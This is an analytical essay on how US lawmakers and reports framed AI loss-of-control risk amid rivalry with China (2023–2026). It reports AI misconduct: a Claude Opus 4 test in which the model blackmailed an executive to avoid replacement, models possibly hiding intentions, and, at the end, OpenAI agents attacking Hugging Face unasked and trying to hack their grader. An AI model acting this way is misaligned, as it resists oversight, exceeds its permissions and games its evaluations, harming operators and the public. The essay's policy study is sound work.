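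At the same hearing, Blumenthal said that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause with "I don't think it's going to happen". In the passage Leach quotes, he explained that AI was a gold rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold and nobody enforcing any rules. Competition among companies was enough to convince him that slowing down was hopeless, even without China.

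### The House China committee hears about two races

The House China committee's 100-minute hearing on June 25, 2025, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", contained more about loss of control than the opening statements of either Senate hearing would suggest. Rivalry framing should be most likely to crowd out the topic at this committee, whose full name includes the words "Strategic Competition".

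Before any witness had spoken, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he said showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army "that has broken loose from human control". A few sentences later he said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He had moved from AI that nobody controls to AI that China controls. But he concluded that no AI should be released until people knew it was safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI", and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to follow human values and the law.

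Mark Beall, who had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, then said there were two races. In the commercial race, America and China compete for economic, military and diplomatic advantage, with AI as the latest tool. Beall wanted America to win it by keeping its technology away from the Chinese military and deregulating at home. The other race is towards superintelligence. He called it "humanity against time" because scientists were warning that people might lose control of such systems. He said this race got less attention because it was harder to understand.

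Beall's written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is blunter than his spoken testimony. In it he calls the danger existential, says that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggests that the two countries may need a treaty. He left all of that out when he spoke, but added a request for a classified government programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of people turning it into a weapon. He kept the idea of a narrow dialogue with China, in case uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, and assured members that he wasn't suggesting "we send the Facebook friend requests". He may have softened his language for a hawkish audience, focusing more on what members could do than on how bad things could get.

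Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that winning was necessary but that America also had to get safety right. He described an experiment in which the company's Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. Claude learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major AI lab did similar things in tests, then added, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

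Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the experiment in which an American model blackmailed its boss, and he asked whether he should worry that his own computer could turn on him. Clark said no, and added that American companies studied such behaviour and published what they found, whereas nobody would know if it happened in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could hide its intentions for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team about a month. By the end of the exchange, the discussion had moved from the American model to the threat from Chinese ones. Clark had a fair point about openness, but publishing a problem doesn't solve it, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

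Dusty Johnson of South Dakota raised the question central to the crowding-out view. Safety and speed seemed to him to conflict, and he asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances of winning. Clark said that Anthropic had seen no such trade-off so far, and compared AI to cars, which he said sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. Johnson wanted to believe him but put the question again to Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. "Absolutely," Mahnken said, twice. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. He was at least partly wrong, since a month later, in Shanghai, Samm Sacks of New America heard about Chinese participants who were arguing for guardrails.

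The trade-off between safety and speed came up again when Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk AI should have to pass checks by an outside body. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He said it was too early to decide because nobody had agreed on the tests, which he hoped to have within a year. He had presented safety to Johnson as good for business, which it may be, but he was more hesitant about requiring checks by law.

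Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to describing the problem as researchers see it. He said AI systems would soon do their own research and development and solve problems in ways "that we can't control". Then he asked how America could harness this while keeping China from doing the same, and what line China must not be allowed to cross. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. Beall said that the danger starts when an AI can build its successors, whichever country it belongs to, and that the government had to start testing for this. Moran agreed completely and concluded, "We have to win this race," taking a warning about any AI with this ability as a warning about China.

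Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. This was the most direct question about loss of control that any member asked. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers, and nobody answered during the hearing.

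### Counting the words

The table shows how often terms for China and for loss of control appear in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The terms for China are "China", "Chinese", "CCP", "PRC" and "Beijing". The terms for loss of control are "loss of control", "lose control" and "uncontrollable".

| Text | China terms | Loss-of-control terms |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, May 2023: three opening statements | 1 | 0 |
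| Senate Commerce, May 2025: two opening statements | 7 | 0 |
| House China committee, June 2025: two opening statements | 18 | 0 |
| House China committee, June 2025: whole hearing | about 130 | 5 |

Across the whole June hearing, terms about China outnumbered terms about loss of control by about 25 to 1. Beall used three of the five loss-of-control terms and Tokuda used the other two. Taken alone, that ratio could support the view that talk of China crowds out attention to loss of control.

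The count misses a lot, however. Krishnamoorthi's remark about a rogue army scores zero because he said "broken loose from human control", which the count doesn't include. Dunn's worry about his computer and Moran's about AI research also score zero. Four of the fourteen members who spoke, two from each party, brought up an AI that people couldn't control. The opening statements in 2023 barely mentioned China but score no higher for loss of control than the others, so a lower count for China evidently doesn't mean a higher one for loss of control.

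How members discussed loss of control is more informative than how often they mentioned it. Everyone who spoke on June 25 was at the same hearing with the same witnesses, so differences between hearings can't explain how their questions shifted. Dunn and Moran both started from a danger that American AI could pose and ended up asking about Chinese AI. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI, but told the witnesses that Americans would follow such norms anyway and that "the concern is China". Members still discussed loss of control despite the rivalry with China, but the rivalry changed whose AI they thought they should do something about.

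Beall would add that without the rivalry they might not have been in the room. He told the committee he was grateful for headlines about the race because they showed that the country had at least partly woken up. Johnson said that what members had heard that day had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them. He then immediately asked where America should put its data centres, so fear apparently did not rule out wanting to go faster.

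### Chips, theft and Mythos

Later hearings had narrower subjects. On December 2, 2025, a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee held one called "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership". The witnesses included Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic. Two days later, the subcommittee's Republican chair and its senior Democrat introduced a bill to keep advanced chips out of China.

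In April 2026 the House China committee held another hearing on AI, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, which conflicted with what Krishnamoorthi had told the same committee ten months earlier. The testimony also weakens Beall's idea of a second race. If Chan is right, loss of control is mainly a problem for American regulators, and a committee whose job is to watch China is poorly placed to deal with it.

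The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on June 11, 2026, titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks told the hearing no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, and that members of both parties wanted to keep America's lead in AI.

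One witness, David Feith, had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. His written testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning about how well AI could hack, and he expected similar moments in biology. He then used the warning to argue for export controls. His evidence for those was strong. Smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's AI computing power. He urged senators to pass a package of bills. The six he described covered chips, the machines that make chips, and the copying of American models. He also said that export controls were fully compatible with light regulation at home.

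Feith's six bills could slow China down, but none would help anyone stop an American system. Mythos was an American model, so the example could just as well have supported domestic testing, which Amodei argued for in the same month. According to the urgency view, a frightening new model will make officials take loss of control seriously, but Feith used Mythos to argue for something he already wanted.

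By January 2026, some members of Congress were tiring of talk about winning the AI race with China. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said at a Ways and Means subcommittee hearing that month that such talk had become "commonplace", and he worried that "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" In April, Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reported that Republicans were using the race to argue for less regulation, quicker permits, coal power and fewer environmental rules for mineral refineries, while Democrats were using it to attack the Trump administration for letting chips go to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, called the competition real but said that people used the story to "unlock" policies that Congress ought to judge on their own merits.

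Nobody in Roll Call's account used the race to argue about loss of control, either for or against. This may be the most ordinary way that talk of a race crowds out the issue. Members used the phrase "AI race" for so many other purposes that they could talk about it all year without asking how the race might end.

Members did talk about their fears outside the hearings. A news report posted by the Office of Rep. Min describes a quiet gathering where House members openly worried about Mythos and its apparent ability to break into banks and government agencies. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, had started the meeting by praising the industry and comparing a company's automated factories to *Star Trek*. They mostly feared hacking, but the report is a reminder that a hearing transcript records only what members are willing to say in public, on a subject the chair has picked.

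On September 23, 2026, Khanna held a hearing on a binding AI agreement with China. He had spent that month writing letters about losing control of AI, so that risk, rather than China, was the reason for the hearing, which is unusual. China was included because he needed it to sign the agreement. A hearing can evidently address both China and loss of control if its organizer already thinks they belong together.

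### Why the comparison settles so little

Neither simple prediction fits the hearings well. The Senate Commerce hearing and the House China committee's hearing took place less than seven weeks apart, and both had titles about leading or winning, but only the second discussed loss of control in any depth. The third view predicts this kind of variation among hearings about China. The opening statements at the 2023 hearing barely mentioned China, and they didn't mention loss of control either.

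But the choice of witnesses could explain that just as well. Cruz invited the heads of OpenAI, the chip company AMD and the computing company CoreWeave, along with the president of Microsoft, who mostly want electricity, chips and customers. The House China committee invited Clark and Beall, who both worried about uncontrollable AI as part of their jobs and would probably have raised it at a hearing on any subject. If the committee had invited three people like Mahnken, its hearing might have included little about loss of control beyond Krishnamoorthi's film clip. The framing may also have influenced the invitations, since a chair who thinks of AI as an industry to promote will invite industry executives.

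Committees also have different jobs. Banking deals with export controls, so we can learn little about its members' fears from a hearing there about chips. Commerce oversees business and technology. The House China committee's job is to examine China, so its members have to keep returning to the subject.

Control of the Senate changed as well. Democrats chaired the hearings that Leach studied, while Republicans chaired the Senate hearings of 2025 and 2026. The move from "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" to "Winning the AI Race" came with a change of chair, so a growing focus on rivalry may not fully explain it. Roll Call notes that Cruz had been warning since 2016 about losing leadership in AI to China.

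Recent news also influenced these discussions. In June 2025, Dunn and Krishnamoorthi both based questions on experiments that Anthropic had just published, so the timing of that research partly explains why loss of control came up. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a much bigger shock, and it gave members who spoke about loss of control that September a real case to cite. Nobody can say how a hearing on China that month would have gone without it.

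Most of these objections don't apply to the pattern within the June 2025 hearing, because everyone there heard the same testimony on the same morning. But it was only one hearing, and Tokuda resisted shifting the discussion to China, as did Krishnamoorthi in his conclusion. The evidence is enough to suspect that hearings about China tend to turn questions about controlling AI into questions about controlling China, but not to say how strong that tendency is.

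### From hearings to committees

None of these hearings led to a law that would make a dangerous AI easier to stop. The proposal closest to Beall's testing programme came from Blumenthal and Hawley, who had run the Judiciary hearings together. In September 2025 they introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. This slightly supports the crowding-out view, because their hearings were about AI in general rather than China, but the two years and six hearings they had to learn the subject may also explain the bill.

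By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Congress had passed none by the end of the month.

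Several senators concluded that the committees were part of the problem. AI falls under Commerce, Judiciary, Banking, Armed Services and several others, so no committee is responsible for asking whether people can control it. On September 29, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Democrats won the Senate in November, the idea became part of a debate over what they should do first, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026).

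In a letter on November 19 to the two candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a select committee with real power and resources. He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them". He mentioned war, blackouts, terrorism and electricity bills, but not China. He and Luján had both attended Cruz's "Winning the AI Race" hearing eighteen months earlier, so a senator who had heard the race argument there could still argue for a far-reaching safety measure without using a rival to justify it. But the letter was also about party strategy, and it came after the July break-in and an election in which AI had been an issue, so it doesn't show that the argument would have worked in 2025.

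In November, the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed a joint select committee on AI systems that automate AI research, which it considered an urgent potential threat to the world. Beall had made the same distinction to Moran. On December 7, Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for a joint committee with full power to pass laws and oversee the industry, like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that a bipartisan AI caucus had also formed by then, while bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches waited in committee.

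The House China committee has no power to write laws. It can investigate, hold hearings and make recommendations, but other committees have to take up its bills, so even a hearing that persuaded every member about loss of control could not have led directly to a law. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and which Slotkin presumably had in mind, could draft its own legislation and became one of the most powerful committees in Congress. It also came to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee, partly because its members saw nuclear technology as a contest with the Soviet Union, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI would have the power to write laws that the House China committee lacks, but its members would have to decide early on whether their job was to keep AI under control or to keep the US ahead of China.

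## What government reports and laws on competition say about loss of control

Written reports are a better guide to what officials will endorse than concerns raised at congressional hearings, which members may not follow up on. Reports take months of drafting and bargaining, and they recommend action.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress every year. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a proposal to build AGI. Its *2025 Executive Summary* (2025) lists the next year's recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises those in the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18. Two House reports from late 2026 are also relevant. One, by the Intelligence Committee, looks back at the attacks of September 11, 2001, and International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could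 Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) describes its material on AI. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announces the other, which is about American companies' use of Chinese models.

The table lists these alongside a State Department-funded report, the White House's AI plan, two bills and a defence law.

| Document | Loss of control | What the authors wanted |
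|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI report, March 2024 | One of its two main dangers | A legal limit on training, licences, safety research |
| USCC, November 2024 | Absent from the AGI recommendation | A crash programme to build AGI |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Absent; covers weapons and hacking | Federal review of the most capable models |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Not by name; admits that models are hard to predict | Research on understanding and controlling AI |
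| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Named and defined | Compulsory federal testing |
| USCC, November 2025 | Absent from the public technology recommendations | Chip tracking, faster use of robots |
| Defence authorisation act, December 2025 | Not by name; "risk mitigation" for AGI | A Pentagon steering committee |
| House Intelligence Committee, September 2026 | Absent from the reported passages | A witness urged leading in AI and denying it to China |
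| USCC, November 2026 | Absent from the reported recommendations | Evaluations and temporary permits for Chinese models |
| House report on Chinese models, November 2026 | Hidden model behaviour, in Chinese models | American alternatives, tracking of Chinese models |

Only Gladstone's report and the AI Risk Evaluation Act explicitly mention loss of control, and neither is mainly about China. This gives some support to the view that talk of a race crowds out attention to loss-of-control risks, but the evidence is rough because people whose job is to write about China will mostly focus on it anyway.

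### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 all twelve members of the commission approved a report whose first recommendation, out of 32, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating for defence orders. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a critical essay from the same week, explained that this rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold and for electrical transformers.

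The recommendation does not cover how to test, contain or switch off an AGI. By contrast, physicists on the original Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The version that Hyperdimensional quoted had "usurp" instead of "surpass", which is closer to what people who worry about loss of control expect, but it was probably a slip.

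*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, compares the two countries' chips, computing power, models and data, and puts America ahead in most of them. One passage discusses control in the sense of control by the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a chatbot gave "safe" answers, and thousands more that it would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The commission treated these requirements as a handicap that might slow China down. It was probably right about the censorship, but a reader could conclude that safety testing is something authoritarian governments do to their own disadvantage.

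Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Hyperdimensional found no mention of AGI in the report's nearly 800 pages outside the recommendation itself, and suspects that somebody inserted it to see how people would react. The essay lists many questions the commissioners should have answered, including who would run the project, whether the government would merge the leading companies, and whether their foreign employees could stay. It also doubts that America would win such a race, because China might be able to build enormous data centres in six months. Although the essay is sharply critical of the plan, it mostly discusses whether the plan would work. It sets aside whether a race would be safe, and its list of questions does not include how to control an AGI.

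This episode counts against the view that rivalry makes officials take loss of control seriously. The commissioners believed in AGI strongly enough to ask for a national programme to build it, but that belief didn't lead them to worry about controlling it. Congress created the commission to study the security effects of economic ties with China, so the commissioners might answer that the safety of American AI was outside their subject. Building AGI was outside it too, so they could also have added a sentence about safeguards.

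### What a safety report had recommended

The government already had a report that took nearly the opposite position. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, the State Department commissioned a study of AI risk from Gladstone AI, a small firm that had been briefing officials on the subject. Gladstone's action plan became public in March 2024. The firm treated weaponisation and loss of control as the two main dangers of advanced AI, and warned that in the worst case either might threaten human survival. It blamed mainly the race between AI companies for making both dangers worse.

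The report proposed making it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Below that limit, developers of powerful models would need permission from a new federal agency. The report also called for safety research funding and tighter controls on chip exports, so it evidently treated restraining American companies as compatible with restraining China.

The State Department paid for the report but did not endorse it, and the government never adopted the limit on training. Mark Beall was one of its three authors, and his "two races" testimony to the House China committee the following year was milder than the Gladstone plan. His co-authors, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, published a second report in 2025 on how to protect a government superintelligence project from Chinese spies and from its own AI. They still treated loss of control as a grave danger,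 but they were now discussing how to build superintelligence safely while competing with China.

### The commission's next two reports

By November 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had dropped the AGI programme from its public recommendations on technology. It may still recommend a version of the programme in secret, because it put one recommendation about advanced technology competition in a classified annex.

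The commission's public recommendations mostly aim to limit China's access to technology and increase America's use of it. The commissioners complained that the United States was stuck in "pilot programs and bureaucratic delays" with robots and other autonomous systems. They wanted a Pentagon task force that could deploy such systems quickly, including in combat. In the same recommendation, they asked for the State Department to lead allied work on arms control for autonomous weapons. None of the other public recommendations comes closer to addressing human control of machines.

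Another of the commission's proposals might incidentally help with loss of control. The commission wanted Chinese customers to rent the most powerful exportable chips over the internet instead of buying them. A company that rents out chips can see roughly how much computing power a customer is using and can cut off access, which would help anyone trying to stop a dangerous training run. But the commissioners asked these companies to look for military use and espionage, and they applied the proposal only to countries of concern.

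The 2026 report has a chapter called "Silicon to Sovereignty: China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", where "control" again means control by China. Of the report's 30 recommendations, the most interesting for loss of control concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission wants Chinese open-weight models to pass independent security evaluations before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Permission would expire after a set time, and companies would have to disclose more about where their models came from.

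In June, Dario Amodei proposed roughly this kind of independent evaluation, with a government able to refuse approval, for the most capable models, whoever makes them. The commission recommended a similar system but chose the models by nationality. An electricity company would need a temporary permit to use a Chinese model, but the recommendation would not cover a far more capable American one doing the same job. The commission's reasons were data leaks and hacking, so it did not have to consider whether a model might resist its operators. Still, if Congress set up evaluators and a permit system for Chinese models, extending them to American ones would be much easier than starting from nothing, though American companies might not allow it.

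### Threats with a foreign sender

The House Intelligence Committee took its warning about a "failure of imagination" from the 9/11 Commission. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, told the committee that before the attacks the government had failed to take seriously "a threat that did not fit existing categories". He thought AI posed a similar challenge.

The Hugging Face break-in, only weeks earlier, fits that description well. But in the passages that International Business Times reports, the committee applied the lesson of 9/11 to familiar enemies: adversaries who use AI for hacking, propaganda and gathering information, and small groups that can now buy tools once available only to states. Buchanan wanted America to keep investing in AI and to "do everything in our power to deny China these capabilities". The committee oversees the intelligence agencies, which know hostile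 states and terrorists best, and this partly explains the emphasis. The news account may also leave out other warnings.

The House report of November 20 comes closer to the problem of control. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released it after a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report's fifth finding is that the risks are rising as Chinese models become more capable, and it includes a warning about behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss. In their foreword, the chairmen add that a model is harder to remove than a telephone mast, because somebody can download it once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products, after which nobody may know where it is running.

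People may be unable to correct or stop a model that nobody can recall, but the chairmen worry mainly about who made it, and on their account a model that misbehaves is carrying out somebody's wishes. They write in the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing".

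A developer may sometimes plant hidden behaviour in a model on purpose, and governments are right to look for it. But the blackmail experiments that Congress heard about in 2025 involved behaviour that nobody at Anthropic had wanted. Inspectors would use many of the same methods to search a Chinese model for sabotage as to search an American model for unintended goals, since in both cases they have to find out what the model does when it isn't being watched. The report's recommendations concentrate on searching Chinese models for sabotage. They also include American alternatives, tracking of Chinese models, shared threat information, penalties for illicit copying and rules agreed with allies.

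In one sentence of the foreword, the chairmen contrast an America "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" with a Beijing that uses stolen intelligence to catch up. In that sentence, the danger is the theft, and superintelligence is only something Americans are building.

### What happened to the Safety Institute

Loss of control once had a small but definite place in federal policy. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report on certain powerful models, which it defined to include ones that might permit the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The government set up the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum required the institute to test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons. The institute also had to test whether models could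 act maliciously on their own or automate the building of other models that did so.

The memorandum was mainly about American leadership in AI, but concern about the rivalry with China did not keep it from including tests for AI that acts without human direction.

In June 2025, after Trump had revoked the 2023 order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its new instructions were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list was open-ended but no longer included the two tests of autonomous behaviour. CAISI also received tasks that arose directly from the rivalry, including assessing foreign AI systems and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that CAISI now also had to guard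 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Competition with China doesn't explain why the word "safety" was dropped. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Kraus traces this to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy. Ted Cruz had accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". People worried about uncontrollable AI used the same word as people worried about biased or offensive chatbots, so a new government that wanted to be rid of the second group was also suspicious of the first.

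Much testing continued under the new name. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the centre under voluntary agreements from 2024, and in 2025 its staff found flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. They also tested Chinese models repeatedly. But by August 2026 CAISI had no director and, according to Ro Khanna, the White House had stopped it from publishing assessments. Some official findings on Chinese models still reached the public. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a judgement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu was better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model. Government testers therefore still have the skills to look for loss of control, but the strongest political demand is for news about China.

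### Control research in a plan for dominance

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race for "global dominance", and one section promises to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan never describes an AI that people could not stop. But despite its focus on rivalry, it usefully acknowledges that even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to trust when lives are at stake.

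The plan proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability and control with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability means working out what is going on inside a model, and control means keeping a system within limits even if it tries to get around them. Both are central to research on loss of control. One of the plan's main drafters was Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and had criticised the commission's Manhattan Project proposal eight months earlier.

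The plan recommends research on controlling AI because it is useful to the military. A general can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so better control makes for better weapons. This is some of the best evidence for the urgency view, because concern with national power led the plan to recommend research that safety advocates also want. But someone who values control because it makes AI usable has no reason to delay using AI when the research is slow, and the rest of the plan is about going faster.

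### Two bills and a law

In December 2024, a month after the commission called for a race to AGI, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Despite its aggressive title, it was a safety bill. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine the most powerful models for their potential to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and developers would have needed the office's approval before releasing them. The senators had apparently decided that talk of dominance would help win support for regulation. But the bill covered misuse but not loss of control, and it expired with that Congress two weeks later, before anyone could tell whether the title would help.

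The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing one of the most advanced AI systems without going through the Department of Energy's tests. The bill's list of harmful incidents includes both loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries. Its definition of loss of control covers systems that evade oversight or shutdown, but also ones that merely act against their instructions, which would include many harmless failures. The department would also have to advise Congress on how likely AI is to reach superintelligence and escape human oversight, and on possible responses, up to nationalisation. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, and Congress has not passed it.

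The subject did enter US law in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act ordered the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must develop policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and on reducing its risks. It must also study the progress of America's adversaries and report to Congress in early 2027.

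"Risk mitigation" is broad enough to include loss of control, and senior officers who have to plan for AGI will at some point need to ask whether they could switch it off. The law sets up a committee to write a report, which is a modest step, and doesn't limit what any company may build. But it is the only binding measure in the table, and it passed because it was part of a defence bill, while proposals about AI alone were not attached to one.

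Being part of a defence bill did not guarantee that a measure would pass either. Senators had added a measure to the same act that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators removed it. A year later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was still asking for something similar, a certificate that chip sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans needed. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the chip measure, while no large company stood to lose money from a Pentagon committee on AGI. How much a measure would cost industry may matter more to its passage than whether its supporters talk about China.

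### The same retreat in other democracies

Kraus compares successive statements by the G7, the group of seven large democracies, and finds that governments with less at stake in the US-China rivalry also stopped writing about AI's dangers. This suggests that China was not the main reason American officials stopped.

From 2016 to 2018 the G7's statements were mostly enthusiastic about AI, with some attention to risks. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the group produced a code of conduct asking AI developers to evaluate risks including "self-replicating" models. This is a loss-of-control risk, since an AI that can copy itself is much harder to stop. In 2024 the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2025 they issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". The main concerns they raised were the strain on electricity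 grids and the chance that some people or countries will miss out.

Kraus gives much of the credit to the Trump administration, whose partners had reasons not to provoke it, and some to competition with China. But France changed its position first. It had proposed bringing general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, and about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing that. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had been founded, and one of its founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying could kill it. The three governments wrote of a "global race of AI", but they wanted European companies to compete in it, and the companies ahead were mostly American.

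Britain also renamed its institute but kept researching loss of control. In February 2025, four months before Washington's change, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Later that year, it began funding outside work on alignment. So a government can remove "safety" from its institute's name and still study loss of control. British ministers talk about competition too, but they rarely present it as a contest with China that Britain has to win, which may have made it easier for the institute to keep studying systems made by friendly companies.

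The G7 comparison suggests that competition with China is only part of the explanation. American pressure helped to produce the 2025 statement, and the wish to beat China partly drove American policy. But according to Buchanan, the G7 code, which contains the self-replication clause, was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to the Biden White House, so the US government helped to put the danger into G7 documents as well as to take it out.

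### Mention, argument and action on paper

Judged by whether they mention loss of control, the documents favour the view that talk of a race crowds it out. Those that focused on China left it out, even when their first recommendation was about AGI. Division of labour explains some of these omissions, but not those in the commission's AGI proposal or in a House report that treated hidden behaviour as a concern only in Chinese models.

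The arguments fit the third view better. Officials argue that tests may miss what a model will do, that nobody can recall a model once it spreads, and that the government may fail to imagine a new kind of threat. These arguments resemble the case for worrying about loss of control, but officials draw different conclusions from them depending on whose model they have in mind. When the model is Chinese, these doubts lead to permits and tracking. The Action Plan applies the same doubts to AI in general and asks for research on control.

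Appeals to rivalry have achieved the most in government action, with a steering committee established by law and a research programme adopted as official policy. Both are weaker than the testing that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed without presenting AI as a race, but their bill has not passed. Congress also did not fund the Manhattan Project for AGI. Appeals to rivalry seem to have worked well for producing cheap measures that no company objected to, whether or not those measures dealt with control.

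Congress has a standing commission on China, the USCC, but none on loss of control, which adds to the imbalance in attention. The USCC has existed since 2000, and in 2024 it held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses. Every November it gives Congress about thirty new recommendations on China. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, October 2026) called for a bipartisan commission on AI, citing as models the 9/11 Commission and a post-Cold War inquiry into the intelligence agencies. Both of those inquiries were temporary. If an AI commission also closed after reporting once, Congress would still take up China every autumn but would have no regular occasion to consider loss of control.

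## How Washington and Beijing answered the September 2026 call to slow AI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly agreed that their industry should slow down. Within two days, President Trump and China's foreign ministry both dismissed the idea. That weekend a reporter asked Trump almost directly whether he cared more about losing control of AI or about competing with China, a question politicians can usually avoid answering.

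Alarm had been building since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to hack the system grading their work. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

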